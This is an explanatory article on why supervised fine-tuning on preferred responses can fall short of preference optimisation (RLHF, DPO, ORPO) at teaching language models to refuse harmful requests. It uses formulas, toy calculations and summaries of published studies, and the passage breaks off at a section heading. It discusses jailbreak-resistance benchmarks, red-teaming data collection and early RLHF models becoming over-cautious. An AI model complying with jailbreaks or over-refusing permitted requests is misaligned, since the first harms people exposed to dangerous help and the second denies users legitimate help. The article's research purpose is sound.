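# Fine-tuning on preferred responses versus preference optimisation: why imitation alone can fall short on harmlessness

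## Two ways to learn from a pair of responses

To build a chat assistant, developers first train a neural network to predict text from the web, books and code. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Much of the fine-tuning data comes as preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two responses to it, and a person or another model labels one response as chosen (preferred) and the other as rejected.

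Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the preferred response in each pair and discards the rejected one. Preference optimisation trains the model on the difference between the two. Its best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Many practitioners expect imitation alone to leave a model more likely to give harmful answers, and in some experiments it does, but in others SFT does as well as preference optimisation or better.

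Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's email account without her knowledge. The chosen response is a short refusal that offers help with recovering the user's own account, and the rejected response is a set of working instructions. SFT trains the model to imitate the refusal by adjusting its weights to make that response more probable, and it doesn't use the instructions. Preference optimisation adjusts the weights to make the refusal more probable relative to the instructions. This can happen because the refusal becomes more probable, the instructions become less probable, or both.

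### What the model starts with

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on text but not yet trained to act as an assistant. It continues whatever text it is given. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Given the request about the neighbour's email, it might continue with similar questions, a scolding forum reply, or the instructions.

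Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum is over the whole vocabulary, and $\theta$ are the network's weights. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for what is being trained. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the product of its token probabilities. Such products are tiny (twenty tokens with probability one half each give about one in a million), so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

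The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so making one response more likely must make some others less likely. It is harder to predict which ones, because the same weights produce the probabilities of every response to every prompt.

### Imitating the chosen response

The SFT loss for one pair is the negative log-probability of the chosen response $y_c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

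This is the pretraining loss applied to different text, except that developers normally exclude the prompt tokens so the model learns to write only the reply. The rejected response $y_r$ does not appear in the formula.

Averaged over a large dataset, the loss has another reading, which needs the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

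$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) derive its link to SFT in *Retaining by Doing*. The average SFT loss equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ plus the entropy of the data, where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that the chosen responses come from. Because the entropy does not depend on the model's weights, minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the data to the model, which researchers call the forward KL.

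Each term in that sum is weighted by the probability of a response in the data, so the loss is large when the model assigns little probability to a response that the data contain. Assigning probability to a response absent from the data, such as the break-in instructions, raises the loss only indirectly, by leaving less probability for the chosen responses.

### Favouring the chosen response over the rejected one

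RLHF begins by turning the pairs into scores. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons, which gives every response a score $r(x,y)$ and ties the chance that a judge prefers one response to the gap between the scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". If the two scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If they differ by two, the higher-scoring response has about an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probabilities. Developers fit a separate network, the reward model, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all the pairs.

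Next the language model writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second penalises the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a frozen copy of it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from, and without the penalty the model being trained may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

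This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The ideal model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so they sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives the refusal a probability of 0.2, the harmful instructions 0.5 and a vague evasion 0.3, and that their rewards are 1, −1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal model gives the refusal a probability of about 0.53 and the instructions 0.18. With $\beta = 0.5$, the figures are 0.80 and 0.04. No finite reward brings the probability of the instructions to exactly zero, and if two responses have the same reward, the one that was more likely under the reference model remains more likely.

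DPO reaches for the same optimum without a reward model and without sampling. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula above for the reward, which comes out as $\beta \log \rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where $\rho^*(y)$ is the ideal model's probability for the response divided by the reference model's. They put this result into the Bradley–Terry model. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute, but it is the same for both members of a pair and cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

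$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_c) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_r)\big), \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the model's current probability of a response divided by the reference model's. The loss falls as the chosen response's log ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. Its gradient pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, most strongly for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

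Some made-up numbers show the contrast with SFT. Suppose the refusal starts at a log-probability of −40 and the instructions at −30, and training moves them to −35 and −45 respectively. The refusal gains 5 and the instructions lose 15, a swing of 20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the term inside $\sigma$ goes from 0 to 2, and the DPO loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13. The SFT loss on the same pair drops from 40 to 35, and would do so whatever happened to the log-probability of the instructions. The DPO loss has a limitation too, because it depends only on the swing and does not fix the level of either probability.

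### Why contrast comes after imitation

Developers normally combine the two methods, running DPO on a model that has already been through SFT, often on the same chosen responses later used for DPO. They do this partly because SFT teaches the model the format of a response. A base model that answers a question with more questions gives annotators little worth comparing, and Lambert calls this initial SFT a prerequisite for RLHF.

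Running SFT first also helps because it makes the refusal reasonably likely before preference optimisation begins. At the optimum, the odds of the refusal against the instructions are the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap in reward. If the reference model refuses one time in a thousand, a gap of two with $\beta = 1$ multiplies those odds by about seven, and the model still refuses less than one time in a hundred. A smaller $\beta$ would raise the odds further, but it would also weaken the constraint that keeps the model's other behaviour close to the reference model's.

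In the standard DPO procedure, the reference model writes both responses in each pair, and people then label them. Rafailov and colleagues also worked with public dialogue pairs from an unknown model. Because they had no reference model for these, they made one by SFT on the chosen responses, so that the model would be likely to write such responses itself. They also used this model as a baseline, called Preferred-FT. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a guide to a fine-tuning service that the company is now winding down, also recommends SFT on the preferred responses, or a subset of them, before DPO.

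A recent case suggests how much this closeness can matter for refusals. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes an SFT model further trained with DPO on over 100,000 preference pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. For safety, the developers tried human-written refusals as the chosen responses, but the SFT model gave these texts low probability, and training towards them inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other abilities. Refusals that the SFT model wrote itself, under a special instruction, taught it to decline unsafe requests without either side effect.

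So the practical choice is between SFT alone and SFT followed by preference optimisation. A comparison of the two has to account for the second model's extra training.

### Harmlessness and two kinds of error

The terms for what such training should achieve come largely from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). A helpful assistant clearly attempts to do the task or answer the question, unless that would be harmful. A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, ideally recognises disguised requests for such help, and takes care when giving sensitive advice. Askell and colleagues add that what counts as harmful varies with people, cultures and context.

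Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. For example, the more useful answer to a request for help with a bank robbery is also the more harmful one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gathered separate preference pairs for each aim and found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. Reward models trained on both kinds of pair handled the conflict.

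Harmlessness therefore needs two measurements. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful content. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 0% on harmful compliance but 100% on false refusal. Instead of harmful compliance, many studies report the refusal rate on harmful prompts, which measures nearly the same thing, though a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing harmful.

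*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) studied safety training in Hausa, a West African language. The models that went through DPO after SFT refused every harmful prompt, and DPO lowered their false refusal rate to 11%. But DPO also made their Hausa worse, and 94 to 95% of the refusals after DPO were rated low in quality. An evaluation needs harmless prompts to detect the drop in false refusals, and quality ratings to detect the damage to the language.

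### The puzzle

In theory, the two methods should give the same result. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) points out that if both aim at the distribution of chosen responses, the forward KL of SFT and the reverse KL of RLHF (which runs from the model to the target) have the same minimum. A model that matched that distribution perfectly would give the break-in instructions no more probability than the data do. But reaching the minimum takes full coverage of possible responses and unlimited computation, neither of which any developer has.

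*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) expresses the same condition by writing both kinds of fine-tuning as one objective, which combines fit to the data with closeness to the reference model. It notes that the closeness term would be unnecessary if the data were complete. The puzzle then concerns the harmful requests that no training pair resembles.

The direction of the KL divergence predicts little unless one also knows what the model started from. Forward KL is usually said to spread the model over everything in the data, and reverse KL to concentrate it on the best responses and abandon the rest. Chen and colleagues simulated both with simple bell curves, training each until it had learned a new target equally well. When the model began as a single curve, forward KL kept slightly more of the old behaviour, losing 0.64 of the overlap with it, compared with 0.70 for reverse KL. When the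 model began as two curves, which they consider closer to a real language model, forward KL lost 0.12 of the overlap, while reverse KL left the old curve largely intact.

Early experiments did not settle the question either. Askell and colleagues compared imitation with preference modelling in models of up to 52 billion parameters, measuring how well each picked the better of several candidate responses. Preference modelling did clearly better on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as summarisation, but little better where answers were simply right or wrong. The choice between refusing and complying looks like a right-or-wrong task, though how well a model refuses is surely a matter of degree.

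There are three competing explanations for why imitation sometimes falls short. The first is that SFT never directly trains the model against the harmful answer. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) notes that SFT has no mechanism to enforce a ranking between responses. The second is that the demonstrations are at fault, since the better of two bad responses is still bad to copy. The third is that the model falls back on the base model's prior, the probabilities it gave to possible responses before fine-tuning, where training provides little information.

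Learning from the contrast between responses can also weaken refusals, which counts against all three. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on general user votes lowered the refusal rate of SFT models by 9.1 percentage points across three sets of harmful prompts, and by 6.8 points when the final stretch of pretraining had included safety data.

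## The view that imitation fails because it never sees the bad response

On this view, models trained by imitation still comply with some harmful requests because SFT discards the rejected response in each preference pair, such as the break-in instructions in the email example.

Askell and colleagues suggested in 2021 that learning "not just what to do but also what not to do" might be more promising than imitating experts. To test this, they trained one model to imitate the better response in each pair and ranked candidate responses by the average log-probability it gave their tokens. They trained another model on both responses with the Bradley–Terry loss and ranked candidates by its score.

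Preference modelling had a clear advantage on three of the nine datasets. The tasks in these were to pick which of two summaries people preferred, the most sensible continuation of an everyday event, and which of two scenarios was more pleasant for the person in it. It gained almost nothing on the six right-or-wrong datasets, which covered working code, the missing last word of a passage, and four tests of ethical judgement (commonsense morality, deontology, justice and virtue).

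Askell and colleagues find the pattern fairly intuitive. When quality is a matter of degree, a developer who relies only on imitation must either keep the very best examples and lose most of the data, or train the model to copy mediocre ones. The developer avoids this choice when all right answers are equally good. Most of the ethics tests also favoured imitation because they offered two labels, such as acceptable and unacceptable, so raising the probability of one largely amounts to lowering the other. This second explanation doesn't apply to code, since a function can fail in many ways, but imitation had an advantage there because the models had already been trained on a lot of similar Python.

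The choice between refusing and complying most resembles the commonsense morality test, on which imitation did about as well. But a chat model writes text instead of choosing a label, so its response can fall between a clean refusal and full instructions. It might lecture the user and then give a rough outline, or refuse but name the tools it won't explain. Annotators who compare two such responses are ranking them. If the 2021 result carries over, contrast should add little on plainly harmful requests and more on borderline ones. It may well not carry over, because the experiment tested only ranking, and a model can recognise a bad answer and still write one.

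### What SFT does to the rejected response

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, ran a small pilot that speaks more directly to what a model writes. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, an open model that Meta released in 2022, on only the chosen responses in Anthropic's public set of helpful and harmless dialogues. As training went on, they also recorded the log-probability of the rejected responses, which played no part in the loss. It rose together with that of the chosen responses, and some rejected responses ended up more probable than the chosen ones. (The rejected responses in this dataset include unhelpful answers as well as harmful ones, and the pilot did not separate them.)

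Hong and colleagues attribute the problem to the SFT loss, which does not penalise tokens other than the target. At each position, the loss multiplies the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary by a label, which is one for the target token and zero for all the others. They conclude that, without a penalty, tokens in the rejected response also become more likely.

This explanation overlooks the softmax. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of token $v$ is

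$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}}{\partial z_v} = \pi_\theta(v) - \mathbb{1}[v = \text{target}]$$

where the last term is one for the target and zero otherwise. Gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction. The target's logit therefore feels an upward push, and every other logit feels a downward push equal to the token's current probability. SFT does penalise tokens outside the chosen response, and it penalises the likeliest ones most.

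However, the penalty applies to only part of the rejected response. Suppose the refusal begins with "I can't" and the instructions begin with "First". Training on the refusal lowers the probability of "First" as the opening word. The loss never evaluates what the model would write after "First", so the probability of the remaining instructions can change only through weights that also produce the refusal. The rise that Hong and colleagues saw must have come through those shared weights.

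Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a way to calculate this influence, and Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, develops it further. Take one small SFT step of size $\eta$ on a training example $u$. For a single token, the log-probabilities at some other example $o$ change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid o) \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(o)\; \mathcal{K}(o,u)\; \mathcal{G}(u)$$

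For a whole response, one adds up the contributions from all its training tokens. Each of the three factors has a plain meaning:

- $\mathcal{G}(u)$ is the gap between the model's prediction and the target on the training example, the same quantity as in the derivative above. It supplies the force and shrinks as the model learns the example.
- $\mathcal{K}(o,u)$ measures how similar the two examples are to the network. It multiplies the gradients of their logits, and it is large when the same weights drive both.
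- $\mathcal{A}(o)$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. It subtracts the average change, because the probabilities must still sum to one.

Fine-tuning on the chosen response thus has two opposing effects on the probability of a similar response. Similarity raises it along with the probability of the chosen response, while normalisation lowers it because probabilities must sum to one. Early in training, the gap between the model's predictions and the chosen response is large, and the first effect can be stronger. As the gap closes, the first effect weakens and the second becomes stronger than it.

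Ren checked this prediction on Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on two Qwen1.5 models. The training data were 5,000 examples from the Anthropic dialogues or from UltraFeedback, a set of responses written by various models. For 500 of the training prompts, Ren tracked 14 kinds of response as SFT proceeded. Rephrasings of the chosen response and other fluent replies, including the rejected responses, became more probable at first and less probable later. Scrambled text, which has little in common with the chosen response, became steadily less probable from the start, a downward push that the absence-of-penalty account leaves out.

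The chosen answer to a different training prompt kept becoming more likely throughout. Its probability rises when the model trains on it directly, and also when the model trains on the chosen answer to the prompt at hand. Ren uses this to explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases that belong to another. The same mechanism could plausibly affect refusals. Directions for getting back into one's own email account are a fine chosen response to an innocent question, but SFT on them may also make them more likely as a reply to the question about the neighbour. Ren did not test harmful requests separately, and all the models were small.

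### A toy case with three responses

A toy model with three possible responses and two parameters illustrates this. Given a harmful request, the untrained model assigns a probability of 0.02 to the refusal, 0.08 to the harmful answer, and 0.90 to off-format text (more questions, a forum thread). One parameter, assistant style, raises the logits of the refusal and the harmful answer equally, since both are direct replies to the user. The other, refusal, raises only the logit of the refusal. Both parameters start at zero.

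With a step size of one, the first step of SFT on the refusal adds 0.90 to the style parameter and 0.98 to the refusal parameter. The harmful answer's logit therefore rises by 0.90, although that answer appears nowhere in the loss. The decomposition gives the same figure. The refusal is 0.98 short of its target, and all of this shortfall raises the harmful answer's logit through the style parameter. The direct downward push on the harmful answer subtracts only 0.08.

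| Training so far | Refusal | Harmful answer | Off-format text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| One SFT step | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Two SFT steps | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Three SFT steps | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Three SFT steps, then refusal parameter raised by 2 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The probability of the harmful answer doubles on the first step, peaks on the second and then starts to fall, the same pattern Ren measured. After three steps the model refuses more than half the time, which a developer might count as a success, but it is still more than twice as likely to give the harmful answer as it was before training, because it has mostly learned to reply like an assistant.

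Now take the gap that preference optimisation works on. The normalising term of the softmax is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

$$\log \pi(\text{refusal}) - \log \pi(\text{harmful}) = z_{\text{refusal}} - z_{\text{harmful}}$$

The style parameter adds the same amount to both logits, so it cancels too, and its gradient is zero. Only the refusal parameter changes, and its gradient is one. Two steps of size one on the gap raise that parameter by 2 and cut the probability of the harmful answer to about 0.04, whereas two more SFT steps would have left it at 0.12.

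The strongest argument for this view is that contrasting the preferred and rejected responses trains the model only on their differences. SFT can't do this, because a single response doesn't show which of its features matter.

If SFT continues, the probability of the harmful answer drops below its original 0.08 on the eighth step, so imitation alone can eventually reduce it on a prompt included in training. If training instead starts with two steps on the gap and no SFT, off-format text keeps a probability of 0.80, since nothing has taught the model to reply. The example also overstates the benefit of contrast, because it gives the model a parameter that perfectly separates refusing from complying. A real network has no parameter dedicated to this, and two real responses differ in length, tone and vocabulary as well as harmfulness.

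### The simplest penalty, and why it was unstable

If the trouble is a missing penalty, the obvious remedy is to add one. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, did so before anyone applied the idea to preference pairs. Their problem was repetition. When their language model wrote by always taking the most probable next token, 43% of its short word sequences were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. They argued that the likelihood objective itself was at fault, and added a term for tokens that the model ought to avoid:

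$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(\text{target}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{unwanted}} \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(c)\big)$$

The added term, weighted by $\alpha$, is near zero when an unwanted token is improbable and grows without limit as its probability approaches one. Welleck and colleagues penalised words that had already appeared in the text, or tokens that completed a repeated phrase in the model's own output. Repetition fell, and the model remained about as good at predicting ordinary text. Fine-tuning on the model's own output needed fewer than 1,500 updates.

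This success does not transfer easily to a refusal and a set of instructions. With a repeated phrase, the developer knows exactly which tokens are wrong, but a preference label covers a whole response, and most of the words in the break-in instructions ("open", "the", "account") are harmless. Penalising them all would damage ordinary writing. Applying the term to the response as a whole avoids that but has almost no effect, because a whole response has such a low probability that $\log(1 - \pi)$ is already close to zero.

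The usual way around this is to subtract the rejected response's log-probability directly, giving the loss

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) + \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$$

People also call this unlikelihood training, but it behaves very differently from the version that Welleck and colleagues used. In their version, the downward push on an unwanted token's logit equals the token's probability, so it shrinks towards zero as the token becomes rare. With the subtracted log-probability, the push equals $\alpha$ times one minus the probability, so it grows as the token becomes rarer. For $\alpha = 1$, it is 0.5 when the token has a probability of one half and 0.999 when the probability is one in a thousand. The loss can keep falling without limit.

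Rafailov and colleagues used a loss of this kind as a baseline for DPO. It was usable on the simple task of writing positive film reviews, but it produced meaningless text on summarisation and dialogue. They attributed this to lowering the probability of the rejected response without limit. The DPO loss limits this effect by giving more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. The weight is $\beta$ times one minus $\sigma$ of the scaled gap, so as that gap goes from 0 to 2, the factor multiplying $\beta$ drops from 0.5 to 0.12.

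A badly balanced penalty causes another problem in the toy case, because the harmful answer is also written in the assistant's style and penalising it lowers the style parameter. The imitation term raises that parameter by the probability of off-format text, and the penalty lowers it by $\alpha$ times the same amount. The two cancel when $\alpha$ is one. With a larger $\alpha$, training gradually moves the model back towards off-format text.

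Even with its brake, DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response, an effect known as squeezing or likelihood displacement. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes this to training that pushes away from the rejected response. The gap between the model's predictions and their targets then grows fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

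Hong and colleagues looked for a gentler penalty that could run alongside SFT in a single stage. Their method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), adds one term to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_c)}{\text{odds}(y_r)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

Here $P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a response, which keeps the values for long responses from becoming vanishingly small, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the contrast. If the chosen response has a $P$ of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.4, the added term is 0.94 before it is multiplied by $\lambda$. If the rejected response's $P$ then falls to 0.2, the term drops to 0.46. ORPO needs no reference model. Hong and colleagues chose odds over plain probabilities because they expected a ratio of probabilities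 to suppress the rejected tokens too severely in a model that had not yet been through SFT.

They then repeated the pilot with the new loss on the same model and data, with $\lambda = 1$. The likelihood of the chosen responses rose about as much as before, while that of the rejected ones now fell. So a mild contrast reverses the rise in the rejected responses, at least in models of this size. On the Anthropic dialogues, a separate reward model scored ORPO's responses higher than those of SFT in 78 to 84% of comparisons, depending on model size. These win rates are weaker evidence about harmlessness, because the reward model was scoring general preference on a dataset that mixes helpful and harmless behaviour.

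### Evidence that the rejected response carries information

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection that the chosen response contains everything worth learning and the penalty only corrects errors left by SFT. The test used chosen responses that were too poor to learn from. If a model still improves, the improvement has to come from the difference between the two responses.

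Researchers removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. The remaining chosen responses were better than the rejected ones but worse than what the Llama models could already write. SFT on these chosen responses lowered the 3-billion-parameter Llama's average score on eight general benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama's from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs instead raised the scores to 59.0 and 64.5.

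A simpler experiment isolates the effect by counting bold section headings. The 3-billion-parameter model normally wrote 5.9 per response. After SFT on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO with three headings as the chosen response and two as the rejected one, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When Geng and colleagues swapped the labels, the count fell to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it barely changed. DPO had moved the model in the direction of the difference between the paired responses, far beyond either example. This is striking support for the argument about imitation, but it is also a concern for training refusals, because a pair in which one response is slightly more cautious than the other contains no information about where caution should stop.

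They also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers over those of a smaller Llama model, so that no chosen response could be better than what it already produced. Its average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points, whereas SFT on the same answers lowered it by 1.2 points and reversing the labels lowered it by 0.7. The gain was small, though it appeared on nearly all the benchmarks.

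Geng and colleagues explain the effect using logistic regression, with a student that learns from two teachers. Each teacher classifies points using a direction in space, and training moves the student along the difference between the two directions. Both teachers may be very inaccurate, but the better one's direction is closer to the true one, so the difference has a component towards the truth. The teachers' other errors do little harm in a space with many dimensions, because they rarely line up with the student's own errors. For a student that is 80% accurate, with teachers at 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues prove that at least nine in ten such pairs of teachers improve the student once the space has more than 2,000 dimensions. The proof concerns a much simpler learner than a language model but, like the toy case, it shows that a difference can contain useful information.

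At full scale, Geng and colleagues used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had been through SFT but not preference optimisation. Its developers had built their preference data with strong models and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues replaced that data with answers from small models, always labelling the larger model's answer as chosen. They also ran six safety benchmarks, three on refusing unsafe requests and three on resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into complying. Higher is better in every column of this table.

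| Preference data used for DPO | General ability | Refusing unsafe requests | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 |

Training on the cheap pairs matched training on the expensive data for general ability, but it did not improve harmlessness and in most cases reduced it. Refusal rates for direct unsafe requests started near the maximum and stayed there, while resistance to jailbreaks fell in all four runs, including by 15 points in the run that improved general ability most.

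Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which all four datasets shared, rarely brought out a difference in safety, in which case the student could not learn about safety from the pairs. They suggest that the worst run may have a more specific cause. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, scoring 57.6 against 71.1, so preferring its answers may have trained the student to be less safe. Their figures only partly support this. Llama 3B is harder to jailbreak than Llama 1B, scoring 80.5 against 74.4, but preferring its answers still lowered the student's score by 8 points. Something besides which model was safer must have contributed to that drop.

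These results support the general claim that a model can learn things from a rejected response that it cannot learn from the chosen one alone. They support the claim about harmlessness only when the rejected response is worse because it is more harmful, as in the email pair. If both responses comply and one is simply better written, DPO on many such pairs may change a model in ways unrelated to refusing.

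The experiments also fit a rival explanation, that SFT did badly because the chosen responses came from models weaker than the one being trained. When Geng and colleagues used responses from stronger models, SFT helped, and the strongest models produced the largest gains. DPO on answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen still beat SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter one, but the Tülu model had already had SFT on human and GPT-4o responses, so it may have had little to gain from more.

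## The view that the demonstrations are at fault

A model trained by SFT may comply with harmful requests because the responses in its training data do. In a preference pair, "chosen" means only that someone judged one response better than the other. Suppose both responses to the question about the neighbour's email explain how to break in, but one adds that this is illegal. The annotator prefers the one with the warning, and SFT then teaches the model to give break-in instructions with a warning. The fault lies in the example, though a different loss function might limit the damage.

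### How Anthropic collected its harmlessness data

The experiments by Hong and colleagues and by Ren used Anthropic dialogues collected by Bai and colleagues. Bai and colleagues paid crowdworkers to chat with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. At each turn the worker saw two replies, picked one and continued the conversation from there. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model into misbehaving (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful reply. In training, the other reply counted as the better one. Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide for themselves what "harmful" meant.

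The researchers chose this procedure so that red-teamers could explore the models' weaknesses fully, but it made the conversations more harmful as they went on. Once a worker has picked working instructions over a refusal, the next two replies both continue a conversation in which the assistant is already helping with the crime, so even the less harmful one may be a bad example. A typical conversation contained about four comparisons, so most of the data came from after the first turn. Later rounds of collection used better models but did little to correct this, because they added only 2,000 harmlessness comparisons to the initial 42,000, while adding 74,000 on helpfulness.

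Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps trying to talk the user out of it. They reported that their data could not teach this, because beyond the first turn the models learned only what not to do, never what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. Askell and colleagues had hoped that contrasting responses would teach models what not to do, in addition to what they learned by imitation, but here that was the only lesson available. A bare "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score, and some of the early RLHF models became over-cautious.

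Bai and colleagues recommend that others ask workers to pick the best reply instead, though some of their own workers got confused when they had to both provoke harm and choose the least harmful answer.

### Copying the better of two responses

A short calculation shows how much harm can survive the choice between two responses. Suppose a model, the sampler, writes two responses to a harmful request independently, and each is harmful with probability $h$. If exactly one is harmful, the annotator prefers the harmless one with probability $a$. If both are harmful or both harmless, the annotator tosses a coin. Responses differ in reward only by whether they are harmful. Then

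$$P(\text{chosen response is harmful}) = h^2 + 2h(1-h)(1-a)$$

The first term covers pairs in which both responses are harmful, so the chosen one is too. The second covers pairs with one harmful response, which the annotator wrongly chooses. If the sampler is harmful half the time and the labels are 90% accurate, 0.25 + 0.05, or 30%, of the chosen responses are harmful. A model that reaches the lowest possible SFT loss will imitate the chosen responses perfectly and therefore comply with 30% of harmful requests.

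RLHF reduces harmful compliance more than imitation does with the same labels. In mixed pairs, the harmless response wins nine times out of ten, which under the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to a reward gap of $\log 9$, or about 2.2. With $\beta = 1$, the optimum multiplies the odds in favour of a harmless response by nine. If the reference model is the sampler, even odds become nine to one, and the harmful compliance rate is 10%. The table also shows the optimum when RLHF starts from a perfect imitator of the chosen responses.

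| Sampler's harmful share | Perfect imitation of chosen responses | RLHF optimum, starting from the sampler | RLHF optimum, starting from the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| 90% | 83% | 50% | 35% |

Better labels would barely help imitation. Perfect labels would lower its figures only to 25% and 81%, because an annotator who sees two harmful responses has to choose one of them. Drawing more responses helps, but slowly. If a sampler is harmful 90% of the time, an annotator who never errs would have to pick the best of 22 responses to bring the harmful share of chosen responses below 10%.

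Real labels may be about as accurate as the calculation assumes. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons, which Bai and colleagues call poor. But if half of all pairs were ties, on which two judges each guessed at random, and each judge were right 90% of the time on the rest, they would agree on just 66% of pairs. The low agreement may therefore reflect how many pairs were ties.

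These figures can support either view. Contrast repaired some of the damage from bad examples, as the previous view would predict, but that damage was in the data before training began. If the developer removed every pair with a harmful chosen response, perfect imitation would reduce harmful compliance on these prompts to zero, below any figure in the table. The two views therefore differ mainly on what happens when the demonstrations are good.

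### What the chosen responses contain

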